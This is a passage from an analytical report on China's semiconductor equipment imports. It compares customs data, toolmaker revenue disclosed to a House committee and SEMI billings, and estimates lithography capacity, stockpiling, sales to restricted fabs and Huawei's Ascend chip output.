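The exporting country and China may also record the same tool in different years, because a tool that leaves Europe in late December may not clear Chinese customs until January. But this delay is unlikely to explain the Dutch gap in 2023. China's imports from the Netherlands surged in the second half of that year, so more tools were probably in transit at the end of the year than at the start. That would have made China's annual figure lower than the Dutch one, but it was higher.

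Countries also differ in what they count. China leaves out temporary imports, leases of under a year and free replacements for defective goods. A replacement part sent under warranty may therefore appear in the exporter's statistics but not in China's. China Customs adds that countries may apply different rules of origin.

These causes are too small to explain the figures for Singapore and Hong Kong, which Silverado says are probably due to re-exports. Hong Kong makes few chipmaking tools, but many pass through it. Hong Kong records them as exports to China, while China records them under the country where they were made. If so, Singapore's figures also combine tools made there with tools made elsewhere.

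The pattern is reversed for Malaysia, with China recording almost three times as much in imports from Malaysia as Malaysia recorded in exports to China. Many Malaysian-made tools probably went through another country first, like the etcher in the example. If they all went through Singapore, they would account for $1.3 billion of Singapore's $2.1 billion surplus, but the data do not show the route.

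The totals support this explanation. Singapore and Hong Kong together recorded about $4.5 billion more in exports to China than China recorded in imports from them. Since the world totals differed by only $0.2 billion, China must have recorded about $4.7 billion more in imports from all other suppliers than they recorded in exports to it. The two sets of figures appear to cover much the same goods but assign them to different countries.

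If China's published data went by the last country of shipment, Hong Kong would have been a major supplier in 2023, and Malaysia's figure would have been much closer to $0.7 billion. The $9.1 billion from Singapore and Malaysia in Nikkei's 2025 figures therefore mostly represents tools with a legal origin there. American-made tools that only passed through Singapore should be in the US figure.

### Offshore production and diversion

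It is usually legal for an American company to build a tool in Malaysia and sell it to a Chinese fab that faces no restrictions, or to ship tools to China from a regional warehouse. But moving production to Southeast Asia does not free a toolmaker from US controls. The foreign direct product rule can apply to tools from Malaysia and Singapore, which are not among the 33 countries that the United States exempted in December 2024.

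Diversion means sending a tool to a buyer or use that the rules prohibit. For example, a trading company could buy a US-made etcher, declare that the tool will stay in Singapore and then ship it to a Chinese fab on the Entity List. The United States would record an export to Singapore, Singapore might record a re-export to China, and China would record an import of American origin. A lawful sale through a warehouse in Singapore could leave the same entries.

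Mirror statistics cannot set an upper limit on diversion. If a smuggler declares an etcher as some other kind of machine, it may be missing from both countries' figures for chipmaking tools. If an unlisted fab imports a tool legally and then passes it to a listed fab nearby, the trade statistics are correct but miss the diversion, which happens after the tool has crossed the border.

Finding such cases requires contracts, serial numbers and checks on where tools end up. Company records can identify buyers that customs totals don't show. Applied disclosed in December 2025 that since 2022 it had received subpoenas from the Justice Department, BIS and the Securities and Exchange Commission about certain shipments to customers in China. The subpoenas don't establish that Applied broke the law.

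### Which country shares hold up

The claim that Japan is China's largest source of tools is well supported. Japan accounted for 26% of China's imports in Silverado's 2023 data, and both countries recorded the same value for the trade. JW Insights, cited by TrendForce, put Japan's 2024 share at 30%, or $14.3 billion. These percentages are also a fair guide to the importance of Japanese companies, because Tokyo Electron builds most of its tools in Japan.

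China's imports of lithography tools from the Netherlands closely track ASML's sales, but the Dutch share of all its tool imports understates the role of Dutch companies because some of them manufacture in Southeast Asia.

The US share fell from 23% in 2016 to 9% in 2025, according to Silverado. This is good evidence that fewer of China's imported tools now come from factories in the United States, but it is a poor measure of how much China buys from American companies. The China revenue of Applied, Lam and KLA equals 37% of Silverado's import total for 2025. Subtracting the estimated $5 billion for services, spare parts and older machines lowers this to 27%, still three times the customs share. Both percentages are rough because the fiscal years differ and some of the revenue may come from goods outside Silverado's count. Including smaller American toolmakers would raise both.

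As a measure of US leverage, the 9% is therefore far too low. The $9.1 billion from Singapore and Malaysia includes other companies' products and mostly reflects manufacturing in those countries, so it can't all be counted as rerouted American tools.

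## Counting sales from company accounts and industry surveys

Toolmakers' own figures avoid the country-of-origin problem in customs data because they record sales by the customer's location. The House Select Committee added up the 2024 China revenue of the five largest foreign toolmakers and got $38 billion. The industry association SEMI surveys a much larger group of companies every month, and its 2024 total for China was $49.5 billion. That is within 1% of the $49.1 billion that Silverado's customs figures imply, although SEMI and Silverado count different things.

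### The five toolmakers' $38 billion

The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained data from all five companies for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. It found that sales of products and services to China made up 39% of the companies' combined worldwide revenue in 2024 and had grown 66% since 2022.

The committee published few figures for individual companies, but there are enough to rebuild the total.

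| Company | China revenue in the committee's 2024 data | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | $11.6 billion | 36% of its €28.3 billion in sales, at the committee's exchange rate |
| Applied Materials | $10.1 billion | Revenue then fell 16%, to $8.5 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Lam Research | $6.3 billion | $3.7 billion from one group of buyers was 59% of its China revenue |
| Tokyo Electron | $5.8 billion | $1.23 billion from one group of buyers was 21.3% of its China revenue |
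| KLA | $4.2 billion | What remains of the $38 billion |

KLA reported $4.0 billion of China revenue for the following fiscal year, so the remainder is plausible. The committee assumed that the companies' data were accurate and did not publish most of the documents, but its total is at least consistent with what the companies tell investors.

The growth figures imply that China accounted for about $23 billion, or 25%, of the five companies' revenue in 2022. Their revenue from the rest of the world fell from about $69 billion to $60 billion over the same two years. China's share therefore rose partly because customers elsewhere bought less. Some toolmakers told the committee they had filled the gap by shipping backlogged orders to China.

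The committee describes the $38 billion as spending by China, but its charts count sales to chip facilities there, including foreign-owned fabs such as Samsung's in Xi'an. The committee also found that companies ultimately majority-owned by the Chinese state accounted for 69% of the five toolmakers' China revenue in 2024, so foreign-owned fabs and private Chinese companies together spent at most about $12 billion.

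China's share also depends on whether one counts revenue or machines. ASML sold 418 lithography machines worldwide in 2024, and 59% of them, or about 247, went to China. But China provided only 36% of ASML's revenue, because it cannot buy EUV machines, the most expensive kind. ASML's China revenue averages €41 million per machine, which overstates the average price because the revenue includes services.

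### Fiscal years, exchange rates and services

The committee added up the companies' fiscal-year sales without aligning the years. Applied's fiscal year ends in late October, Lam's and KLA's end in June, Tokyo Electron's ends in March, and ASML's matches the calendar year. The committee notes that fiscal 2024 had ended for four of the five companies before December 2024, so Tokyo Electron's must have ended in March 2024. One company, which the committee does not name, supplied calendar-year data instead. Unless that company was Tokyo Electron, three of the four quarters counted in Tokyo Electron's "2024" sales were in 2023.

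We can estimate roughly what aligning the years would do, assuming that each company's sales were even within each fiscal year:

- Applied's China revenue for calendar 2024 would be about $0.3 billion lower, because its sales fell in the following fiscal year.
- Lam's and KLA's would together be between $0.1 billion and $0.2 billion lower.
- Tokyo Electron's would be $0.7 billion higher if its sales grew as fast as China's total imports in 2024, and $1.2 billion higher if they grew as fast as imports from Japan.

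These changes partly cancel out and would add between $0.3 billion and $0.8 billion to the total. The error for a single company can be much larger. For example, moving Lam's 2025 fiscal year by three months raises its China revenue by 11%.

The comparison with 2022 has the same problem, but it matters little here because the baseline mostly reflects sales before the main US rule of October 2022. Fiscal 2022 ended before that rule for Tokyo Electron, Lam and KLA, and only weeks after it for Applied.

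ASML reports in euros and Tokyo Electron in yen. The committee used the same exchange rates for every year, $1.14 per euro and $0.0071 per yen, but the averages for 2024 were about $1.08 and $0.0066. At the average rate, ASML's China revenue of €10.2 billion was worth $11.0 billion, about 5% less than the committee's $11.6 billion. The same correction lowers Tokyo Electron's figure from $5.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Together, the two corrections reduce the $38 billion total by about $1 billion. China's 39% share hardly changes, because the corrections also lower the companies' worldwide revenue.

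The committee's fixed exchange rates are suitable for measuring growth. The yen lost about 13% of its dollar value between the 2022 and 2024 averages, so converting at each year's average rate would have made Tokyo Electron's growth look weaker than it was. Fixed rates are less suitable for comparing a single year's revenue with totals from other sources.

Services make a bigger difference than calendars or currencies. ASML earned €21.8 billion from machines in 2024, and the other 23% of its sales came from services and upgrades, the same share as Applied's in fiscal 2025. If that share also applied to the China sales of every company except Lam, and Lam's overall share of 38% applied to its own China sales, nearly $10 billion of the $38 billion did not pay for new machines. The true amount may be lower, partly because US rules restrict support for advanced Chinese fabs.

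The committee correctly labels its total "products and services", and that total is the right one for judging how much China's existing fabs depend on foreign companies. An estimate of new production capacity should start from a figure closer to $28 billion.

The committee had only part-year data for 2025, which it scaled up to a full year. Such estimates can be inaccurate. For example, SEMI reported China's billings as $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2025, which would scale up to $41 billion, but the full-year total was $49.3 billion.

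### SEMI's monthly survey

SEMI runs its survey jointly with SEAJ, the Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan. More than 95 equipment companies report their billings every month, according to SEAJ (2026). The associations sort the figures into seven regions and more than 22 types of product and publish the results about six weeks after the month ends, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). Billings for China reached a record $49.5 billion in 2024 and fell 0.5% in 2025.

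Billings are the amounts that companies invoice. SEMI also calls these figures "sales" and "spending", and news reports often call them shipments, though a company may ship a machine in one quarter and invoice part of its price in another.

The survey covers more than the machines that process wafers. SEMI (2025) put worldwide sales of wafer fab equipment at $104.3 billion in 2024, including fab facilities and equipment for photomasks. Its growth rates imply another $7.5 billion for test equipment and $5 billion for assembly and packaging. None of these categories is for repairs or spare parts, but it is unclear from SEMI's releases whether some companies include them in the sales they report.

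SEMI assigns billings to regions and does not separate buyers by nationality, so tools for foreign-owned fabs in China count toward China's total.

The survey's coverage of Chinese toolmakers is harder to establish because neither association names the companies that report. The number of companies is also uncertain. The earlier release gave more than 95, but SEAJ's *2026年第1四半期販売高は、前年同期比14%増の366億米ドル* (2026), published two months later, gives more than 80. If companies joined or left the survey, some of the measured growth would reflect that change.

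SEMI's figures are well suited to comparing regions because the same companies report for all of them. SEAJ's table shows that North America, South Korea and Taiwan together spent $50.7 billion on equipment in 2024, slightly more than China, and $68.1 billion in 2025, 38% more than China. When the House committee's leaders first wrote to the toolmakers, they cited reports that China was buying more equipment than the United States, South Korea and Taiwan combined. The table does not support that claim for either full year, though it may have been true for part of 2024.

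### What each total includes

| | Silverado's customs count | Committee's five toolmakers | SEMI's billings |
|---|---|---|---|
| China total for 2024 | $49.1 billion | $38 billion | $49.5 billion |
| Smaller foreign toolmakers | Yes | No | If they report |
| Chinese toolmakers | No | No | Not disclosed |
| Foreign-owned fabs in China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tools that foreign companies build in China | No | Yes | If the company reports |
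| Spare parts | Most | Yes | No published category |
| Repairs and software | No | Yes | No published category |
| Used tools from dealers | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Freight and insurance to China | Yes | Usually not | Not disclosed |
| Date that counts | Customs clearance | Booking of revenue | Invoice |

The customs total and SEMI's total each include items that the other leaves out, but the totals can still agree by coincidence if those items are worth about the same. The two largest such items are probably spare parts and Chinese-made tools, and we can estimate both for 2024.

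Parts and testers made up about 13% of Silverado's total in the 2025 reconstruction from Bank of America's data. The same share of the 2024 total would be $6.2 billion. The House committee cites a domestic share of 14% for Chinese toolmakers in 2023, and the same share of SEMI's 2024 total would be $6.9 billion. The table below starts from Silverado's $49.1 billion and shows what SEMI's total should be under each combination of assumptions.

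| | If SEMI leaves out parts | If SEMI includes parts |
|---|---|---|
| If SEMI covers Chinese toolmakers | $49.8 billion | $56.0 billion |
| If SEMI does not cover them | $42.9 billion | $49.1 billion |

SEMI's actual figure, $49.5 billion, is close to two of the four results, the one for new machines from all toolmakers and the one for machines and parts from foreign toolmakers only. A survey that covered some parts and some Chinese toolmakers would also fit. The agreement between the totals therefore cannot show whether SEMI covers Chinese toolmakers.

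The estimates behind this table are rough. The left-hand column is too low because it leaves out testers, which SEMI counts. The figure for Chinese toolmakers could also be wrong. The committee cites a 3.2% share of the world market for them in 2023, which would be $3.7 billion of SEMI's worldwide total for 2024. That looks too low for more recent years. Yicai's *半导体设备企业三季报* (2026) reports that Naura, a large Chinese toolmaker, had revenue of 31.5 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, up 15%. This implies that Naura alone had revenue of about $5 billion in 2025, though some of it came from products for other industries.

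Estimates of China's domestic share need data from the Chinese toolmakers themselves, because their sales can't be found by subtracting imports from SEMI's total. That subtraction gives $0.4 billion for 2024 and minus $1.8 billion for 2025.

### Growth in one series and a fall in the other

Silverado's import total rose 4% in 2025, or about $2 billion, while SEMI's billings for China fell by about $0.2 billion. Timing alone could explain the difference. China imports about $2 billion of equipment in an average two weeks, so if the average delay between an invoice and customs clearance had shortened by two weeks during 2025, imports would have risen by about that much relative to billings.

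Yicai reports that Chinese toolmakers book a sale only after the customer has installed and accepted the machine, which typically takes 3 to 24 months from delivery. Naura's revenue for 2026 may therefore include machines that started running in a fab in 2025. If SEMI's survey covers Chinese toolmakers, its figures could include those machines earlier, depending on when the companies invoice their customers.

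Changes in what China bought could also make the two series diverge. A rise in imports of parts or used machines, for instance, might appear only in the customs total. Outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed without SEMI's company-level data.

Both series show that China's purchases in 2025 stayed within 5% of 2024's. They also show purchases peaking at the same time. SEMI (2025) noted a rise in shipments to China in the third quarter of 2025, and in Bank of America's customs tracker imports jumped to $7.1 billion in September. But neither series can show whether China's purchases rose or fell slightly over the year, because the differences in coverage and timing between the two are larger than the change.

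### Do five companies hold 80 to 85% of the market?

The House committee estimated the five toolmakers' share of the world market at 83% by dividing their $97.5 billion of revenue by SEMI's total of $117.1 billion for 2024. But the revenue includes services, and SEMI's total may not.

Using average exchange rates for 2024 lowers the five companies' revenue to about $95 billion, or 81% of SEMI's total. Removing services lowers it much more. If the service shares are the same as in the estimate for China, about $24 billion came from services, parts and some older machines. The remaining $71 billion is 61% of SEMI's total, or 68% of wafer fab equipment alone. The second comparison is fairer because other companies make most test and packaging equipment.

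| Revenue of the five companies | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $97.5 billion, as the committee counted it | All equipment, $117.1 billion | 83% |
| $95 billion, at average exchange rates | All equipment, $117.1 billion | 81% |
| $71 billion, without services | All equipment, $117.1 billion | 61% |
| $71 billion, without services | Wafer fab equipment, $104.3 billion | 68% |

The committee's range is therefore correct only if SEMI's total includes most of the companies' service revenue. If it doesn't, the five companies sell 60 to 70% of new equipment. Their share would be even lower if SEMI misses many Chinese toolmakers, because the world market would then be larger than $117.1 billion.

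Trade with Japan also suggests that smaller toolmakers matter more than the committee's range implies. China imported $14.3 billion of equipment from Japan in 2024, according to JW Insights. Tokyo Electron's China revenue for that calendar year was probably no more than about $7 billion, even including services, so at least half of the imports from Japan probably came from other companies, such as Screen, Nikon and Canon.

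A lower market share means that controls on these five companies alone would leave more equipment available to China than the committee's figure implies. To restrict the rest, governments would have to cover dozens of smaller suppliers, many of them Japanese. The five companies may still have considerable leverage, since a fab cannot replace a missing EUV machine with more cleaning tools.

### The latest quarters

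In the table below, China's billings for the third quarter of 2025 are the annual total minus the other three quarters. The second-quarter figure comes from TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Surge 24% in Q2 2025 to $33.07 bn*, and most of the others come from the quarterly release by SEAJ (2026).

| Quarter | China | World | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $10.3 billion | $32.1 billion | 32% |
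| Q2 2025 | $11.4 billion | $33.1 billion | 34% |
| Q3 2025 | $14.6 billion | $33.7 billion | 43% |
| Q4 2025 | $13.1 billion | $36.3 billion | 36% |
| Q1 2026 | $11.0 billion | $36.6 billion | 30% |

China remained the largest market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of South Korea at $8.9 billion and Taiwan at $8.8 billion. China's billings fell 16% from the previous quarter but were 7% higher than a year earlier.

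That 7% rise conflicts with the customs data. SemiAnalysis found that China's tool imports fell 13% in January to April 2026 from a year earlier. The fall in April was only 7%, so imports must have fallen more than 13% in the first quarter. If imports and billings both started from about $10 billion, they moved apart by at least $2 billion in that quarter.

Growth in sales by Chinese toolmakers might explain some of this, if SEMI's survey covers them, but Naura's revenue grew by only about $0.6 billion over the first nine months of 2026, or $0.2 billion per quarter. Other Chinese companies would have had to add far more than Naura to close the gap. Imports of parts, which SemiAnalysis leaves out, and invoices for machines that cleared customs in 2025 may each explain some of the rest.

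The customs data are the better evidence of whether China was buying less from abroad in early 2026, because they contain only imports. Most toolmakers' forecasts for their 2026 sales to China are consistent with the customs data.

Worldwide billings grew much faster later in 2026. They reached $40.5 billion in the second quarter, according to SEMI (2026), and $48.8 billion in the third, according to EconoTimes. SEMI (2026) announced on 3 December that third-quarter billings were 45% higher than a year earlier. These totals do not show how much China bought. If Chinese billings had stayed at the first quarter's $11.0 billion, China's share of worldwide billings would have dropped to 23% by the third quarter.

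SEMI also publishes forecasts, which are much less reliable than its billings figures. In July 2025 it forecast worldwide sales of $125.5 billion for that year, but the actual total was 8% higher. In July 2026 it forecast $165.9 billion for 2026. Billings for the first three quarters come to $125.9 billion, so sales would have to fall by 18% in the fourth quarter for that forecast to be right. SEMI expected China's growth to slow in 2026 but expected China to remain the largest market through 2028.

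## Turning tool purchases into chipmaking capacity

Customs values, billings and company accounts measure purchases, but export controls are meant to limit how many advanced chips Chinese fabs can make. A new tool adds to that number only when it is running in a fab that has all the other tools it needs. Outsiders can see very little of what happens between the customs declaration and the finished chip.

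### From an order to a working chip

| Step | What has to happen | Why the purchase may not add chips |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | A fab orders the tool | The fab may be buying early, ahead of new controls |
| Delivery | The toolmaker ships it and it clears customs | The tool may go into storage |
| Installation | Engineers connect it to power, gases and vacuum lines | The building may not be ready, or the supplier's engineers may be barred |
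| Qualification | The fab runs test wafers until the results are good enough | Some tools take many months to pass |
| Wafer output | The tool joins a production line | Another type of tool may be the bottleneck |
| Working chips | The fab tests the chips and a packaging plant finishes them | Yield may be low, or memory may be missing |

These steps take long enough that tools imported in one year may not contribute to finished chips until a later year. Chinese toolmakers typically wait 3 to 24 months after delivery for a customer to accept a machine. In its model of Huawei's output, the research group Epoch AI allows another five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip. If foreign tools take as long to be accepted, a machine delivered in January 2025 would first contribute to a finished chip between September 2025 and mid-2027.

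In August 2026, the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times reported that new tools were taking longer to arrive and that even used ones were becoming scarce, because spending on AI data centres had raised demand for chips. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese toolmakers had record orders running into 2027, but that component shortages could delay deliveries.

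Some purchased tools are never used to make chips for sale. Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools, partly to copy them and partly to equip its own fabs, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. An earlier SemiAnalysis report, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), describes fabs that install a Chinese tool beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both so that the Chinese toolmaker can calibrate its machine.

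Spare parts and repairs add no capacity, but a fab gradually loses capacity without them. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's servicing. American companies no longer support advanced Chinese fabs, but companies from allied countries still have staff at SMIC and Huawei facilities. Patel and colleagues (2024) estimated that if the United States cut off all tools and servicing with any US content, existing advanced fabs would be severely handicapped within six months, if they could run at all. Total past purchases are therefore an upper limit on the number of machines in use, and the true number depends partly on whether the Dutch and Japanese governments let their companies keep servicing them.

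Purchases in a given year also differ from the equipment already in the fabs. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) cites figures from the Chinese research firm Jiwei showing that Chinese-made tools accounted for about 23% of sales but 35% of installed tools. The most likely reason for the gap is that the sales share measures money while the installed share counts machines, and Chinese tools tend to be cheaper.

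### The surge of October 2023

Cao's *China sees surge in value of semiconductor-manufacturing equipment orders* reports that China imported $4.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in October 2023, up nearly 80% from $2.4 billion a year earlier. BIS had announced tighter rules that month, to take effect a month later, and Cao interpreted the jump as stockpiling. Toolmakers, however, said their sales to China were rising because they were filling orders from 2021 and 2022.

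The 80% rise overstates the surge because it compares October 2023 with October 2022, when the main US rule came out and disrupted trade. Silverado's total of $42.5 billion for 2023 averages $3.5 billion a month, and October was only about 20% above that. Even 20% is slightly too high, because Cao's figure includes flat-panel machines and Silverado's does not.

The timing supports the toolmakers' account, at least for October. Large machines take many months to build, so few tools ordered in response to the October rule could have cleared customs that month. But Chinese fabs had been expecting tighter controls since the main US rule a year earlier, and they could have pressed suppliers to deliver existing orders sooner. Patel and colleagues (2025) describe a regular pattern in which Japan and the Netherlands often match new US controls six months late or not at all. Chinese companies use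 the gap to rush in years' worth of equipment, paying Japanese toolmakers extra for faster delivery.

The purchase of a single machine can reflect both stockpiling and a delivery backlog. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, so a Chinese fab that ordered a scanner in 2021 may already have been stockpiling, and the toolmaker that delivered it in 2023 was clearing a backlog. To separate the two, an analyst would need three dates that customs data don't include: when the customer ordered the machine, when it first asked for delivery and when the machine went into production.

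Imports rose to about $49 billion in 2024, which doesn't settle the matter either. They should have fallen after a single round of stockpiling or once suppliers had cleared a single backlog, so fabs must have kept placing new orders, whatever their reasons.

China's purchases of ASML's machines are consistent with continued buying ahead of controls. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero after the Dutch restricted ASML's newer immersion models, and buyers turned to the NXT:1980i. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Chinese fabs may have feared that the NXT:1980i would be restricted next, but a boom in building 28 nm fabs would have led to much the same orders.

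The evidence of stockpiling is much clearer for memory chips than for tools. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. BIS announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly in total. They also report that CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected BIS to put it on the Entity List, which BIS then didn't do.

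### How many wafers a scanner can process

A production line can go no faster than its slowest group of tools. If lithography is the bottleneck, the line's capacity is

wafers per month = machines × wafers per hour × working hours per month ÷ exposures per wafer

The last term matters because a wafer returns to the scanner for each layer, and more than once for layers that need multiple patterning.

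ASML advertises 275 wafers per hour for one version of the NXT:1980i. Fabs get less in practice because they stop to change masks, check alignment and redo faulty exposures. SMIC publishes neither its speeds nor the number of exposures in its 7 nm process, so the inputs here are round assumptions: 200 wafers per hour, 600 working hours a month (82% of the total) and 30 immersion exposures per wafer. One machine could then process

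1 × 200 × 600 ÷ 30 = 4,000 wafers per month

If the process needs 60 exposures, the answer halves to 2,000.

The table applies the formula to two outside estimates. Patel and colleagues (2025) give what they call a conservative estimate of 45,000 wafers per month for SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025. The last column uses the Centre for Technology & Statecraft's estimate of 179 NXT:1980i machines from 2024 and 2025.

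| Immersion exposures per wafer | Wafers per month from one machine | Machines needed for 45,000 wafers | Wafers per month from 179 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6,000 | 8 | 1,074,000 |
| 30 | 4,000 | 12 | 716,000 |
| 60 | 2,000 | 23 | 358,000 |

Even at 60 exposures, the scanners from those two years could process about eight times as many 7 nm wafers as SMIC's entire estimated advanced capacity. If they also ran at half the assumed speed, they could still process about four times as many. If both outside estimates are roughly right, most of these scanners must be making older logic chips or memory, waiting for other equipment, or sitting in storage.

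The number of scanners China buys is therefore a very poor guide to its advanced output. The same arithmetic supports the case for country-wide controls, because 12 to 23 machines, or 7 to 13% of the 179, would be enough for all of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. A fairly small number of transfers from older fabs could therefore matter a great deal.

Scanners may not be the bottleneck. Splitting a pattern across several masks adds exposures, but the method that grows new lines along the sides of old ones mainly adds deposition and etch steps. Huawei has filed patents on a version that quadruples the lines, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). A fab that relies on this method needs fewer scanners but more etchers and deposition tools for the same output. An analyst would have to repeat the calculation for every type of tool and take the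 lowest result, but nobody outside the fab has the data to do this.

### Which fabs received the tools

The same scanner can serve a 28 nm line or a 7 nm line, so analysts try to work out who bought it, starting with the locations in customs records. TechInsights found imports concentrating in Shanghai, Beijing and Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, where several fabs linked to Huawei are based. However, SMIC has operations in Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen, so a rise in imports to any of the three places could reflect its purchases.

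Corporate records help connect companies that appear separate. The House Select Committee found that one subsidiary of Shenzhen's state asset agency owns the chipmakers SwaySure, PST and PXW as well as the toolmaker SiCarrier. All four work with Huawei, but Huawei is not their registered owner. Common ownership makes it easier for the companies to share equipment, but it doesn't prove that they do.

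Using satellite images, Patel and colleagues (2024) identified two SMIC fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an enclosed track that carries wafers automatically between them. BIS had listed one of the fabs, which makes advanced chips, but the other could still import node-agnostic tools for older chips. They also found that Pengjin, an unlisted start-up, was building across the street from PXW. A company could also have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab. The images are strong evidence that the rules would be easy to evade, but they can't show what travels over the bridge or what is inside the buildings.

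SemiAnalysis used this kind of evidence, together with company reports, to estimate that Huawei's fab network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, 27% more than in 2023. That would make the network, which bought almost nothing in 2022, the world's fourth-largest buyer. More than half of the equipment would come from American companies. Adding SMIC and CXMT would put the group second only to TSMC.

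The $7.3 billion figure is an October 2024 forecast, and it depends on which companies are counted as part of the network. The forecast's growth rate implies spending of $5.7 billion in 2023, for a total of about $13 billion over the two years. A year after the forecast, SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei had bought "over $9B" of tools. The two totals may cover different companies or periods, but the gap between them is a reason to treat $7.3 billion as a rough estimate.

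The committee's data make it plausible that American companies sold the network more than $3.65 billion, as SemiAnalysis's estimate requires. In 2024 Lam alone sold about $3.3 billion of products and services to Chinese customers that the US government had not yet restricted but would restrict by February 2025. SwaySure and PST, both top customers of all five toolmakers, were among the companies restricted in that period. The data don't confirm that sales to the network were that high, because Lam's total may include companies outside it.

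### Two ways to count sales to restricted companies

The House Select Committee calls a Chinese company "restricted" if it or a known parent or affiliate is on any of three US lists: the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits investment, or a Defense Department list of companies tied to China's military. Only the Entity List requires export licences, so a sale to a restricted company may have been legal without a licence. The committee did not investigate whether any toolmaker broke the law.

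It counted sales to these companies in two ways. One count includes a sale only if the customer was already restricted at the time. The other includes all sales to customers restricted as of February 2025, even if the restriction came after the sale.

| 2024 sales | Customer restricted at the time | Customer restricted by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lam, share of China revenue | 7% | 59% |
| Tokyo Electron, share of China revenue | 21% | 51% |
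| Two US toolmakers, share of worldwide revenue | 2% | 20% |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron, share of worldwide revenue | 9% | 19% |

The choice of list changes who appears to be supplying these companies. The two non-US toolmakers depended more than four times as heavily as the two American ones on customers that were restricted at the time. The two pairs depended about equally on customers on the February 2025 list.

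The trend in Lam's sales to restricted Chinese customers also depends on which list of restricted customers is used. The share of Lam's China revenue from customers restricted at the time fell from 29% in 2023 to 7% in 2024, while the share from customers on the later list rose from 39% to 59%. The committee suggests that Lam may have replaced restricted customers with newer companies doing the same work. Another possibility is that the newer companies were equipping their first large fabs in 2024 and would have bought heavily from Lam anyway.

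In 2024, the five toolmakers made $5.0 billion in sales to customers that were restricted at the time, or 13% of their $38 billion in China revenue. The committee gives the broader count, which covers customers on the later list, for only four of the five. Those customers provided 45% of the four companies' China revenue from 2022 to 2024.

The narrower count is the right one for judging whether toolmakers stopped selling to a company once the US government had listed it. The broader count is better for estimating how much equipment is now held by companies that worry the US government. However, it rises whenever the government lists another company, even if no tool has moved, because it then includes that company's past purchases. Neither count separates a company's advanced fabs from its older ones.

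### Huawei's AI chips as a test

Finished chips provide only a rough check on all these estimates, because the number produced is also uncertain. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend processors, China's best-known AI chips, on its 7 nm lines, and estimates of how many Huawei produced in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Source | Ascend output in 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | At most 200,000 | Chips manufactured in China |
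| Press reports cited by the House committee | 250,000 | Equivalents of the 910C model |
| Patel and colleagues (2025) | 805,000 | All models, including those with foreign parts |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | All models, including those with foreign parts |

The committee's other figure was 800,000 for the 910C alone. If that came from SemiAnalysis, it was an overstatement, because Patel and colleagues (2025) counted 653,000 of the 910C out of a total of 805,000.

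Much of the gap comes from what each source counts. The main part of an AI chip is the logic die, the silicon that does the computing. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, according to SemiAnalysis. A 910C contains two dies and the older 910B contains one, so the 805,000 chips needed about 1.5 million dies. SemiAnalysis puts the 2024 total at 507,000 chips, mostly 910Bs, which needed at most another 0.8 million. Even if a fifth of the dies were lost in packaging, TSMC's dies could have supplied the chips for both years without any from SMIC.

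An output of 800,000 finished chips is therefore compatible with BIS's figure for chips made in China. But Patel and colleagues think the 200,000 figure is far too low, because SMIC could make over a million dies a year with a small share of its advanced capacity.

We can test that claim roughly. About 80 dies of the 910C's size, 665 square millimetres, fit on a standard 300 mm wafer. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12% of chips measuring 800 square millimetres would work at the same defect density. Applying the same relationship to the 910C gives a yield of 18%, or about 14 working dies per wafer.

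| If SMIC had made all the dies for | Wafers per month | Share of 45,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 chips (all 910C) | 2,400 | 5% |
| 805,000 chips (SemiAnalysis's mix) | 8,700 | 19% |

Both totals fit within SMIC's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, although its average capacity during the year was probably lower. The totals differ by 6,300 wafers per month, which two to four scanners could handle under the earlier assumptions. Import data covering hundreds of machines cannot show which total is right.

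Memory probably limited output more than logic dies or scanners did. Patel and colleagues (2025) estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million Huawei 910C chips. They expected this stockpile to run out and Chinese suppliers to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They therefore forecast that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 unless smuggling made up the difference.

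The 2026 evidence points to a rise instead. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of Epoch AI's longer report, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The longer report divides these chips by the source of their memory.

| Model | Chips in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese suppliers can make |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or previously smuggled foreign HBM |
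| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM |

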